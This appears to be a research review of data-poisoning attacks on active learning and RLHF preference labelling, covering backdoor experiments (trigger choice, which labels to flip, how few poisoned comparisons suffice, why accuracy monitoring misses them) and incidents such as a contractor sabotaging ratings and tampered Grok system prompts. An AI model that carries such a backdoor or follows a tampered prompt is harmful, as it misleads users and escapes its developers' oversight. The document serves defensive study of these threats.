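| CIFAR-10, noise | 81.5% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 51.0% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.2% |

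Altering the batch after selection worked better than attacking the pool in all 12 comparisons, by 16 points on average. Its success was also steadier. On MNIST with the warping trigger, it stayed at about 100% throughout, while the success of the pool attack moved between about 60% and 100% before ending nearly as high in the last round.

The percentages for the two attacks have different denominators. The pool for MNIST and CIFAR-10 held 47,400 images, so 1% of the pool was 474 images, whereas 1% of the 15 selected batches was only 225. The batches held 22,500 images in total, or 47% of the pool, so if the trigger had no effect on selection, about 225 of the 474 images altered in the pool would have entered training, the same number as in the batch attack. The attacker with access to the batch therefore did better with about half as many alterations. The results don't show how many of the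 474 the model selected, so it isn't clear whether the pool attack did worse because fewer of its images entered training or because they entered at less useful times.

This was also a weak attack on the pool. The attacker didn't try to raise the images' uncertainty scores, as the attackers in the ALA and Double-Cross experiments did, and a better-prepared attacker might have closed some of the gap. However, the thesis doesn't explain how the images altered before selection were labelled. If they kept false labels chosen by the attacker, the experiment left out the honest labeller who would normally correct them, which made the attack look stronger than it would be in practice.

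The comparison used only the small network, which was usually the easiest to attack in the main experiment. It supports the general claim that access after selection is more valuable, but 16 points is not a reliable estimate for other models.

### Why altering confident examples worked

In the main experiment, the attacker chose images from the batch in three ways: those the model was most uncertain about, those it was most certain about, or a random selection. With 75 altered images per round, the results were:

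| Data | Network | Most uncertain | Random | Most certain | Accuracy lost with most certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 97.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 0.1 points |
| MNIST | ResNet | 19.4% | 91.4% | 97.5% | 18.2 |
| MNIST | Inception | 84.2% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 1.4 |
| GTSRB | Small | 94.9% | 96.3% | 95.1% | 3.5 |
| GTSRB | ResNet | 45.5% | 79.1% | 94.6% | 66.3 |
| GTSRB | Inception | 72.1% | 65.4% | 54.6% | 8.7 |
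| CIFAR-10 | Small | 33.1% | 72.8% | 89.8% | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 7.2% | 18.7% | 80.5% | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception | 53.8% | 64.7% | 91.8% | 1.4 |

Altering the images the model was most certain about gave the highest success in six of the nine cases. Attacks on selection instead make images more uncertain, because a poisoned image must be selected before it can have any effect. The model must then learn the trigger from the image, and uncertainty may not help with that. When Zhi and colleagues tried their weaker trigger, for example, the model selected most of the poisoned images but the attack usually failed. An insider who edits the selected batch doesn't need to influence selection, and can choose the images from which the model best learns the trigger.

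"Most certain" also means only most certain within the batch, since the model had selected all these images because its predictions for them were uncertain.

Mendez's explanation is that the model learns images it is confident about more firmly, along with any trigger they carry. Another possibility is that when a clear image is given a false label, little in the image except the trigger predicts that label. If the model already gives a blurred picture some probability of being a cat, it can learn the false label "cat" from the picture itself, without relying on the trigger. If the picture is plainly a truck, the trigger is mainly what distinguishes it from correctly labelled trucks. Mendez doesn't test either explanation in the thesis.

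### Would accuracy monitoring notice?

Mendez concludes that accuracy on clean images was largely unaffected, and this is true of most settings. With batches of 1,500, the loss in accuracy was below 5 points in 37 of the 54 average results in the thesis. For the small network on MNIST, altering 1% of each batch produced success rates of 94% to 97% and changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the backdoor.

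However, the exceptions are large and include some of the most successful attacks. When the attacker altered 5% of each batch and chose the most certain images, ResNet's accuracy on traffic signs fell by 66 points, which even a casual check would reveal. The attack success rate of 94.6% is also doubtful, because such a damaged model may put many images in the target class whether or not they contain the trigger. The same caution applies to ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 80.5% but accuracy fell by 32 points.

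The loss of accuracy also depended on the trigger. When Inception was trained on traffic signs, the checkerboard trigger reduced accuracy by 25 to 35 points at every batch size, while the white squares reduced it by less than 2. In the direct comparison, attacking the pool before selection reduced accuracy more than attacking the batch after selection. On traffic signs, accuracy fell by 16 to 32 points with the pool attack and by 9 to 14 with the batch attack.

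Accuracy monitoring therefore catches some of these attacks, but a patient insider could choose the settings it misses. The results for random and uncertain images are probably a better guide to how well a hidden attack would work than the highest success rates in the thesis.

### When the attacker must keep the correct label

An insider might be able to edit the images in a batch but not their labels, for instance because a separate system stores the labels. Mendez tested this case by letting the attacker add the trigger only to images that belonged to the target class. The attacker could alter up to 2% or 5% of each 1,500-image batch (30 or 75 images).

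On CIFAR-10, the warping trigger succeeded 92% of the time against the small network at the higher limit. On traffic signs, it succeeded 44% of the time and the noise trigger 22%. Against ResNet on traffic signs, the noise trigger succeeded 0.04% of the time.

A shortage of suitable images probably explains much of the difference. If a batch contained every class equally, 1,500 images would include 150 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but only about 35 of each traffic sign. An attacker allowed to alter 75 images would then have too few of the target sign to use the full allowance. The model's selections can reduce the supply further. In the MNIST runs with ResNet, the number of target-class images in the batch fell in later rounds, perhaps because the model had become confident in classifying that digit and no longer selected it.

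### Early rounds and late rounds

In Mendez's main experiment, attack success rose mostly in the first 5 to 10 rounds and then levelled off. Mendez infers that a model is most vulnerable early, while it is still forming its internal representations, and recommends concentrating defences in those rounds.

The experiments don't establish this, because the attacker altered images in every round. Mendez didn't compare an attacker who stopped after round 5 with one who started in round 10. The accumulation of false labels could also produce much the same curve. Suppose the model starts with 1,200 clean labels and the attacker falsifies 75 in each batch of 1,500. If all the labels remain in the training set, false ones make up 2.8% of it after round 1, 4.3% after round 5, 4.6% after round 10 and 4.7% after round 15. Most of the increase comes early, even though the attacker falsifies the same number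 of labels in each round. Success rates that are already close to 100% also have little room to rise.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied timing directly in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, although for a much simpler learner. They trained linear classifiers on a stream of 400 examples, updating the parameters after each example and using each only once. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could alter a limited number of examples anywhere in it.

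In this kind of learning, later examples gradually overwrite the effect of earlier ones, which favours attacking late. But developers often reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, as training goes on, and a late example then has little influence. Wang and Chaudhuri tested a constant rate, a slow decay in proportion to 1/√t and a fast decay in proportion to 1/t, where t is the position in the stream. By the 100th example, the rate has fallen to a tenth of its starting value under slow decay and a hundredth under fast decay.

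Their attack programs searched for the most damaging positions, and mostly chose these:

| Learning rate | Only the final model matters | Every model along the way matters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Late | Early, sometimes spread out |
| Slow decay | Late | Early, sometimes spread out |
| Fast decay | Early | Early |

The right-hand column applies to a malware detector that a company updates and uses every month, because an early error harms every later version until training corrects it. The middle column applies to a model that a company trains over many rounds and releases once. For such a model, the last few batches before release could be the most exposed.

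Early poison is more dangerous in active learning than in this setting, because old labels usually stay in the training set and affect later selection. But late poison matters more if a team trains mainly on its newest batch. The combined evidence supports checking early batches carefully, but doesn't justify relaxing the checks on later ones.

Wang and Chaudhuri suggest preventing any single model from depending too heavily on a few examples, for instance by averaging the classifiers from the second half of training. They didn't test whether this works.

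The study also tested plain label flipping at the start of the stream, at the end and at random positions. Even the most effective of the three did less damage than attacks that altered the examples themselves. Since the study reports only the best result each time, it doesn't show when a dishonest labeller would do the most harm.

### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

A labeller who can't edit images can still plant a backdoor with false labels alone, using an attack called FLIP. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 by changing 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels (3%). The trained model then classified 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the attacker's chosen class, although no training image had contained the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

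In FLIP, the attacker trains models on a separate copy of the data that contains the trigger and records how the models develop. The attacker then uses optimisation to search for false labels on the clean images that would make another model develop in the same way.

The attacks with the high success rate used a faint wave pattern as the trigger. With a small patch in the corner of the image, Dey and Islam measured a success rate of 32.4%, whereas the original paper had reported 99.9%.

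FLIP also requires far more access than most labellers have. The attacker chooses which labels to change from the entire training set, and in the truck-to-deer attack the false labels included 1,297 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of trucks, about a quarter. A data engineer who merges a completed dataset could make those changes, but a labeller in an active-learning loop has to answer one batch at a time without knowing what the model will select next. Dey and Islam used ordinary training on a fixed dataset, so their results don't show whether FLIP would work in an active-learning loop.

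### How much does wider access add?

Suppose a labeller handles 50 items in a batch of 1,000 and falsifies them all, while an engineer can edit 500 labels but changes only 50. Both falsify 5% of the batch, but the engineer can pick the most damaging 50 out of 500.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied this difference in ordinary training. Their attacker sees the current model in each round and calculates which false labels would push training furthest from the direction it would take with honest labels. For the same total number of false labels, an attacker with access to more of the data often did more damage than one who could change a larger share of the labels in a small part of it. The clearest evidence comes from the simple task of telling handwritten zeros from ones.

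Labels chosen in this way also did more damage than the same number of random flips, both in simple classifiers and in a small neural network. An ordinary labeller, who can't see the model, is probably closer to the random case. But the study measured only general damage, and a labeller who wants one spyware program to pass as benign can tell which label to falsify without calculating anything.

The simulated attacker can also choose new false labels each time the model goes through the data, whereas a labeller normally labels each example once. The attack is therefore closer to what an engineer with continuing access to the model and the training files could do.

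### False labels in an active-learning loop

Few experiments have tested plain label flipping by a dishonest labeller in active learning. Mendez cites one from 2020, by Jing Lin, Ryan Luley and Kaiqi Xiong, in which a method designed to withstand malicious mislabelling averaged 89% accuracy, against about 50% for random sampling. Recent work mostly concerns honest mistakes, and even that work is limited. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, say label errors in active learning are rarely studied, and *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) makes a similar point about deep networks.

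The most detailed recent simulation is in Uy's *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026). Uy trained simple classifiers on three small tasks: identifying malignant tumours, detecting forged banknotes and recognising gamma rays in telescope data. Each classifier started with 20 correct labels and requested five more at a time until it had 120. Uy flipped between 0% and 30% of the labels in the rest of the pool, either at random or more often on difficult examples, and repeated each setting 100 times.

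With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 points of accuracy, averaged over the whole process. It was still better on average at every error rate up to 30%. On the tumour data, errors concentrated on difficult examples reduced the advantage by about one point more than random errors did, but there was no clear difference on the other two tasks.

This result only compares two ways of selecting examples, so false labels could seriously damage both models while uncertainty sampling remained slightly ahead. The simulated labeller also made untargeted mistakes, and the first 20 labels were always correct. A dishonest labeller could concentrate on one class or on the first batch, so a result at a 30% rate of honest error is weak evidence of how much deliberate falsification an active learning loop can withstand.

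Uy also compared the two kinds of error when the classifier had received about the same share of false labels in both cases. Errors on difficult examples did not clearly do more harm than random errors. On the telescope data they did less, by 1.4 points when the pool's error rate was 10% and 1.9 points when it was 15%. The reason is unknown, but the result is consistent with Mendez's finding about confident images. A false label may have more effect on an example that would otherwise be easy.

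Some acquisition functions could give a single false label more influence. When labels are scarce, a learner may choose examples that represent as many of their neighbours as possible, then move on to other parts of the pool. Shafir and colleagues point out that a mislabelled example can then stand for its whole neighbourhood, which the learner treats as explored and doesn't prioritise again. Their method looks for suspicious labels and treats the area around them as unexplored. It improved results on several image datasets with simulated errors, but they didn't test it against a labeller trying to mislead the learner.

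Mixing in random selection would not solve the problem either, because a labeller who deliberately mislabels ordinary items will receive the same number of them whichever selection rule the model uses. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2017 that mixed selection could defeat their attack even with a labeller who makes mistakes, but their attacker had to get planted examples selected.

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) found in simulations that choosing who labels each item, based on each labeller's estimated accuracy and the model's uncertainty about the item, reduced the number of wrong labels. The method assumes that labellers make honest mistakes. An insider could label accurately for months to earn a high accuracy estimate, then falsify a few important labels. A system that relies on past accuracy might assign those very items to the insider.

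## Experiments on poisoned feedback for language models

To teach a language model which answers people prefer, developers show labellers two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A dishonest labeller can poison this data just by picking the worse answer. Many of these choices are matters of opinion, so a false label can be hard to prove. Several groups have simulated this attack, mostly on fixed datasets rather than in an active-learning loop.

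### How a choice trains the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. In the first, developers use the labellers' choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 1 between the scores gives a 73% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices.

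Both methods penalise a model by −log P for each choice, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the labeller picked. If the model scores the better answer 3 points higher, the penalty is 0.05 for an honest label and 3.05 for a false one. The difference between the two penalties always equals the difference in scores, so a false label conflicts most with the model when the model strongly favours the better answer.

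### Choosing comparisons actively

Preference collection becomes active learning when developers use the current model to decide which comparisons people label. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that favours unfamiliar prompts and comparisons the model is uncertain about. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the method needed 33% less human feedback than random selection.

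Other systems select comparisons in which one answer seems much better. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends choosing comparisons by how strongly the model prefers one answer, and finds that adding an entropy score helped little. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favours large predicted gaps in quality, and matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

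Majority voting gives preference data little protection because honest labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons, according to the Bayesian paper. If every comparison has a right answer and labellers err independently, those agreement rates imply error rates of about 28% and 15%, respectively. In a vote of three with one insider, the insider's false answer would win between 27% and 48% of the time, compared with about 10% in the earlier example, where honest labellers erred 5% of the time.

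### Corrupting the reward model is easier than corrupting the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a labeller who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and then picks the more harmful answer. They altered part of a public dataset of 42,537 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the reward model gave the safer answer the higher score:

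| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), the reward model favoured the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so routine tests would have missed the change.

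The language model itself was much harder to corrupt. Its answers showed the backdoor only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100). Poisoning 3% was enough if they ran PPO over the data twice, which gave a weaker backdoor, or poisoned only prompts about one topic, which gave a backdoor that generalised poorly. Both model sizes became vulnerable at about the same share of poisoned comparisons. *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested 22 models, also found that larger models were not reliably more resistant.

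This attacker resembles a contractor who both writes prompts and judges the answers, as each labeller did for the original dataset. Rando and Tramèr note that developers could give the two jobs to different people. That would stop a labeller from adding a trigger to prompts, but not from using wording they already contain as a trigger. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the trigger was a question beginning with "How", and the attacker manipulated choices to favour longer answers. The poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean one to 70% of those questions and 54% of others.

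Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that developers reused the same prompts in both stages. Their dataset contained answers written by other models, so they could not test how the attack would develop if labellers judged fresh answers each round, and they warn that the results might then differ.

### Random flips and chosen flips

With DPO, an attacker may need far fewer false labels if they can choose which comparisons to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same dataset with three 7-billion-parameter models. Their attacker first trains a model on clean data, then poisons the comparisons in which that model most strongly favours the honest choice.

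GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 with 0.5% of comparisons poisoned in this way and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. A second measure showed a smaller advantage, with scores of 2.46 and 3.02, so the eightfold reduction in poisoned comparisons is approximate.

Those attacks used a trigger. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, chosen by the same method, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. A single labeller is unlikely to control that much of the data.

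An attacker with a narrower aim needs to poison much less data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped labels to raise or lower a reward model's scores for particular answers. In a safety task using LLaMA-7B, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with 0.3% of labels flipped. Some other tasks required flipping 1% to 10% of labels.

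Wu and colleagues list hired and bribed annotators among the possible attackers. One of their methods, which flips the comparisons most similar to the target answers, often worked as well as gradient-based methods. A labeller could roughly imitate it by reading the answers, but only for comparisons in their own queue. An attacker may need to poison a smaller share of the data than the published figures suggest. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how to replace a set of flips with a smaller set that produces the same reward model.

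#### The same number of flips, chosen in different ways

The most direct comparison of random and deliberate flips comes from Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. (This is not the Yang who studied malware drift.) They took 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, flipped 48,000 of them (30%) and trained a simple DPO model. The table shows how far the model's preferences moved from those of a model trained on honest labels, where zero means no change:

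| Labels flipped | No defence | Correction for random errors | Most influential 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Most influential | 0.155 | 0.304 | 0.018 |
| Targeted | 0.289 | 1.079 | 0.335 |

The most influential comparisons here are those whose two answers differ most in the model's numerical representation. Flipping them did almost four times as much damage as flipping the same number at random. For the targeted attack, a program picked flips that would together move the model towards the attacker's goal, and these did seven times as much damage.

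The correction for random errors worked well on random flips but made the targeted attack almost four times worse. Removing influential comparisons worked only when the attacker had flipped those same comparisons. A system that tolerates careless labellers may therefore still fail against a dishonest one. However, flipping 30% of the labels is a deliberate stress test, and the model only ranks fixed representations of text, so the ratios may differ for a full language model with 1% of labels flipped.

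The targeted attack needs the whole dataset, so an engineer who merges labels is better placed to carry it out than someone who supplies them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) explains that an attacker can plan it before training starts because, in this kind of model, flipping a given label changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far.

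To reach a chosen target exactly, the flipped labels must cancel the gradient from the honest labels at that target. This takes at least G/(2β) flips, where G is the size of that gradient and β is the DPO setting that scales each comparison's effect. With G = 100 and β = 0.1, for example, the attacker needs at least 500 flips.

#### What active selection might add

An active learning rule that selects comparisons with large predicted gaps will tend to pick the same ones as Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker. A malicious labeller who can't see the model might therefore be given comparisons where each false label does unusual harm.

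The labeller would also benefit from access to the developers' model, which an outsider would struggle to replace. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. This matches the image experiments, where poisoned images prepared on a substitute model gained little from active selection.

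The effect may depend on the training method. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons with the largest gaps, their reward models were affected about as badly as by random poisoning. A rule that selects uncertain comparisons would also avoid those with large gaps.

None of these attacks tests the idea directly. The three active-selection papers measure how many labels a learner can save, while the attacks above use fixed datasets in which the attacker makes the selection. Research on online feedback comes closer to an active-learning loop. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a study by Hao and Duan in which labellers give feedback in sequence and the system combines it as a weighted average. This resembles repeated labelling, but the study addresses how to weight each labeller, not which comparisons to label.

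### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than the share?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with model size. The team, which included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger followed by gibberish to the training data.

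Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. With the standard amount of training text for each model size, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to training on a labelled dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. According to the formula they fitted to the results, the attack needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 50% of the time, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact formula is uncertain, because others would fit nearly as well.

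One person could easily submit twenty poisoned examples, and collecting more honest data would barely reduce their effect. Even a small percentage of poisoned data may therefore be unsafe, which strengthens the case for limiting how many labels each account can contribute.

Active learning helps an attacker more if success depends on the share of labels that are poisoned rather than the number. In that case, a system that needs one-sixth as many labels can be poisoned with one-sixth as many false ones. If success depends on the number, the attacker needs just as many false labels as before, and they may be easier to find because they make up more of the smaller dataset.

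Timing also affected the attack in fine-tuning. It worked best when poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, and later clean training mostly removed a backdoor learned at the start. An active learning loop that retrains on all its labels in random order would spread the poisoned ones evenly, whichever rounds they came from.

#### Why the result may not apply to preference labels

Each poisoned document in the pretraining experiments contains a full example of the unwanted behaviour, which is hundreds of words or word fragments of gibberish. A preference label only marks one of two answers as better, and the labeller usually wrote neither. Gibberish is also simple to learn, and a more complex behaviour might take more examples.

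Later training can also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German when its input contained a trigger. Fine-tuning the model to answer in English reduced the attack's success almost to zero. They did not show that any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the full process that turns a model into a chatbot.

Evidence from preference training is also mixed. Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset size, so their results cannot show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the data (5%) or a fixed number of poisoned comparisons (about 2,100). They suspect that the share matters more, because two passes over data with 3% poisoned worked less well than one pass with 5%. But showing a model the same examples twice is different from adding new ones.

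A theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, cited by Yang, Xu and Lai, is another reason for caution. In that analysis, the number of comparisons an attacker must inject to dictate the model's overall behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This goal is more demanding than planting a backdoor.

### When models supply the labels

An automated labeller can repeat one mistake across a whole dataset. If a model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets every one wrong on a topic that covers 3% of the data, it produces 300 false labels. That is more than the 212 that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models, although those 212 examples also contained a trigger.

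*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) studies an attacker who controls the platform that trains the reward model. The platform finds comparisons about a chosen topic and, in some or all of them, reverses which answer is marked as preferred. The reward model then scores answers on that topic wrongly. An engineer who merges labels could do the same.

In RLHF, the reward model acts as an automated labeller when it scores answers in the second stage, so Rando and Tramèr's results give some evidence about what happens when such a labeller is corrupt. At 4% poisoning, the 7B reward model favoured the harmful answer in about 70% of test comparisons with the trigger, but the language model did not learn the backdoor. At 5%, the reward model favoured the harmful answer in about 72%, and the language model learned the backdoor. The change in the reward model may not be the cause,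 since the number of poisoned prompts in the second stage also rose. But the results show that a language model trained with a corrupt labeller doesn't always learn the backdoor.

Models that write training examples carry a different risk. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, developers prompt a "teacher" model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it produces unrelated data, such as number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Because the data contains no mention of cats, a reviewer who read every example would find nothing to remove.

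Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and another group found it in Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, teams that update the whole model may avoid it. LoRA is also practical for preference training, and Pathmanathan and colleagues used it in their experiments.

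In the number experiments, the teacher wrote the text. A model that only chooses between two existing answers passes on much less information per example, so these experiments do not establish that hidden traits can spread through preference labels.

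## What incidents and field studies show

No confirmed case of an insider poisoning an active-learning loop appears to be public. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports the closest case, in which an anonymous contractor said they sometimes deliberately chose the worst answers when rating AI models' output. In the other known incidents, either insiders tampered with something other than labels, or outsiders gained access to a labelling company and, as far as is known, only took information.

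Lists of real-world poisoning cases have the same gap. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), has a section on insiders and crowdsourced labelling, but none of its four case studies involves a labeller. In one, members of the public changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 by talking to it. Another covers the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places content where AI developers may collect it. The other two, on web-scale datasets and on models that predict doses of the drug warfarin, come from academic research.

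This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because nobody knows how many loops have been checked for them. A false label looks like an honest mistake, and in the experiments described earlier many backdoors left accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. A company that did find bad labels might treat them as poor work, drop the contractor and relabel the items without asking whether the errors were deliberate. If it did suspect sabotage, announcing this would invite customers to question every model trained on the same data. Contractors are also unlikely to report attacks publicly. Those who described OpenAI projects to Cox spoke anonymously because their employers didn't permit them to talk to the press.

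### The contractor who chose the worst answers

The contractor had worked on training models for several AI companies. They told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by either choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. This is the simplest form of the preference attacks described in the previous section. The sabotage came to light because the contractor told a journalist, not because a check caught it.

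It is also one person's unverified account. Nothing shows which models the labels reached, whether they had any effect, or whether the developers used active learning to choose the comparisons.

The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 200 people each judge 100 different comparisons, and honest labellers pick the worse answer 15% of the time. A saboteur who picks at random half the time and the worse answer the other half gets 75 of their 100 comparisons wrong on average, 60 more than an honest labeller. Those 60 extra errors are 0.3% of the 20,000 labels.

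Wu and colleagues' attack worked with the same share of labels, but it targeted particular answers, and the contractor described no target. Random, untargeted choices would mostly make the reward model slightly less accurate.

This behaviour should also be easy to notice if two people judge the same comparisons. In the example, two honest labellers would agree about 75% of the time, while the saboteur and an honest labeller would agree only about a third of the time. A contractor who answered dishonestly on only one topic would be much harder to detect.

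### Insiders who tampered with something else

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern worked on the advertising technology team, according to Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Quinn reports in *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* that the intern was a doctoral student apparently unhappy with how the company allocated its resources.

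ByteDance described interference with training and did not report altered labels or examples, so the case is closest to the retraining stage of the loop and may not be data poisoning. It is still useful evidence about who might sabotage a model from the inside. The insider was junior, had enough access to disrupt a training project, and seems to have acted on an ordinary workplace grievance.

The extent of the damage is disputed. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts it at $10 million. ByteDance denied that the damage exceeded that amount or that the incident had affected a training system with thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train models. It said its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*. The high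 figures circulated as rumours and the denial comes from the company, so neither establishes how much damage occurred.

ByteDance confirmed the dismissal in October, about two months after it happened and after speculation had spread on Chinese social media. Without those rumours, the public might never have heard about it.

xAI's chatbot Grok provides two more cases, both involving its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it answers anyone. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt that Grok used on the social network X. VentureBeat quotes xAI's explanation that the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

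xAI said that whoever made the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt had bypassed the company's code review for prompts, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Three months earlier, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that on a rogue employee, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

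Neither change affected training data, which probably made both easier to discover. A new prompt alters the chatbot's next reply, so users saw the results at once, and xAI explained the May incident within two days. A false label has no effect until the model is retrained, and even then people may not notice it. Restoring the old prompt also undoes the whole change, whereas correcting a false label may not undo all of its effects.

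The Grok cases matter for a team that relies on code review to protect its acquisition function or label-merging script. An engineer who can bypass review to change a prompt might be able to change those files the same way, and the effect would be far less obvious.

### Break-ins, open documents and accounts for sale

An attacker could also become an insider by breaking into a labelling company's systems. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source software library. Reports that call the library "poisoned" are referring to this code, not to training data.

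The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with the data supplier Mercor after a breach, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The concern was stolen information, including details of how leading developers train their models, rather than altered labels. An outsider could use such details to learn how a developer selects examples, but that alone may not help an attacker much, since Zhi and colleagues' attack gained little without access to the real model. An intruder who could also change Mercor's data would be more dangerous, because Mercor supplies several developers.

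Scale AI, another large supplier, kept files for projects with Google, Meta and xAI as public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open them and could edit some of them, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Business Insider reviewed 85 such documents, thousands of pages in all. The files included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects.

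An attacker who could edit the labelling instructions could produce false labels without being a labeller. If someone changed a rule about which answers to prefer, honest contractors would follow it, and comparing their answers would not reveal the change because they would all agree. No report suggests that anyone did this.

A saboteur could also buy a labeller's account. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by AlgorithmWatch, describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, which offer paid online data work. These companies pay according to local wages, so a worker in a poorer country can earn more with a European account. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts, according to an extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them. The AI-training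 companies ban resale, but accounts were still for sale.

The number of groups doesn't show how many people label data under someone else's name, especially since some sellers are scammers with no accounts to sell. Buyers seem to want better pay rather than a chance to sabotage a model. But the market weakens two common protections. A saboteur who buys an account may inherit its previous owner's good record instead of spending months earning one, and a person with several accounts can get around a limit on labels per account.

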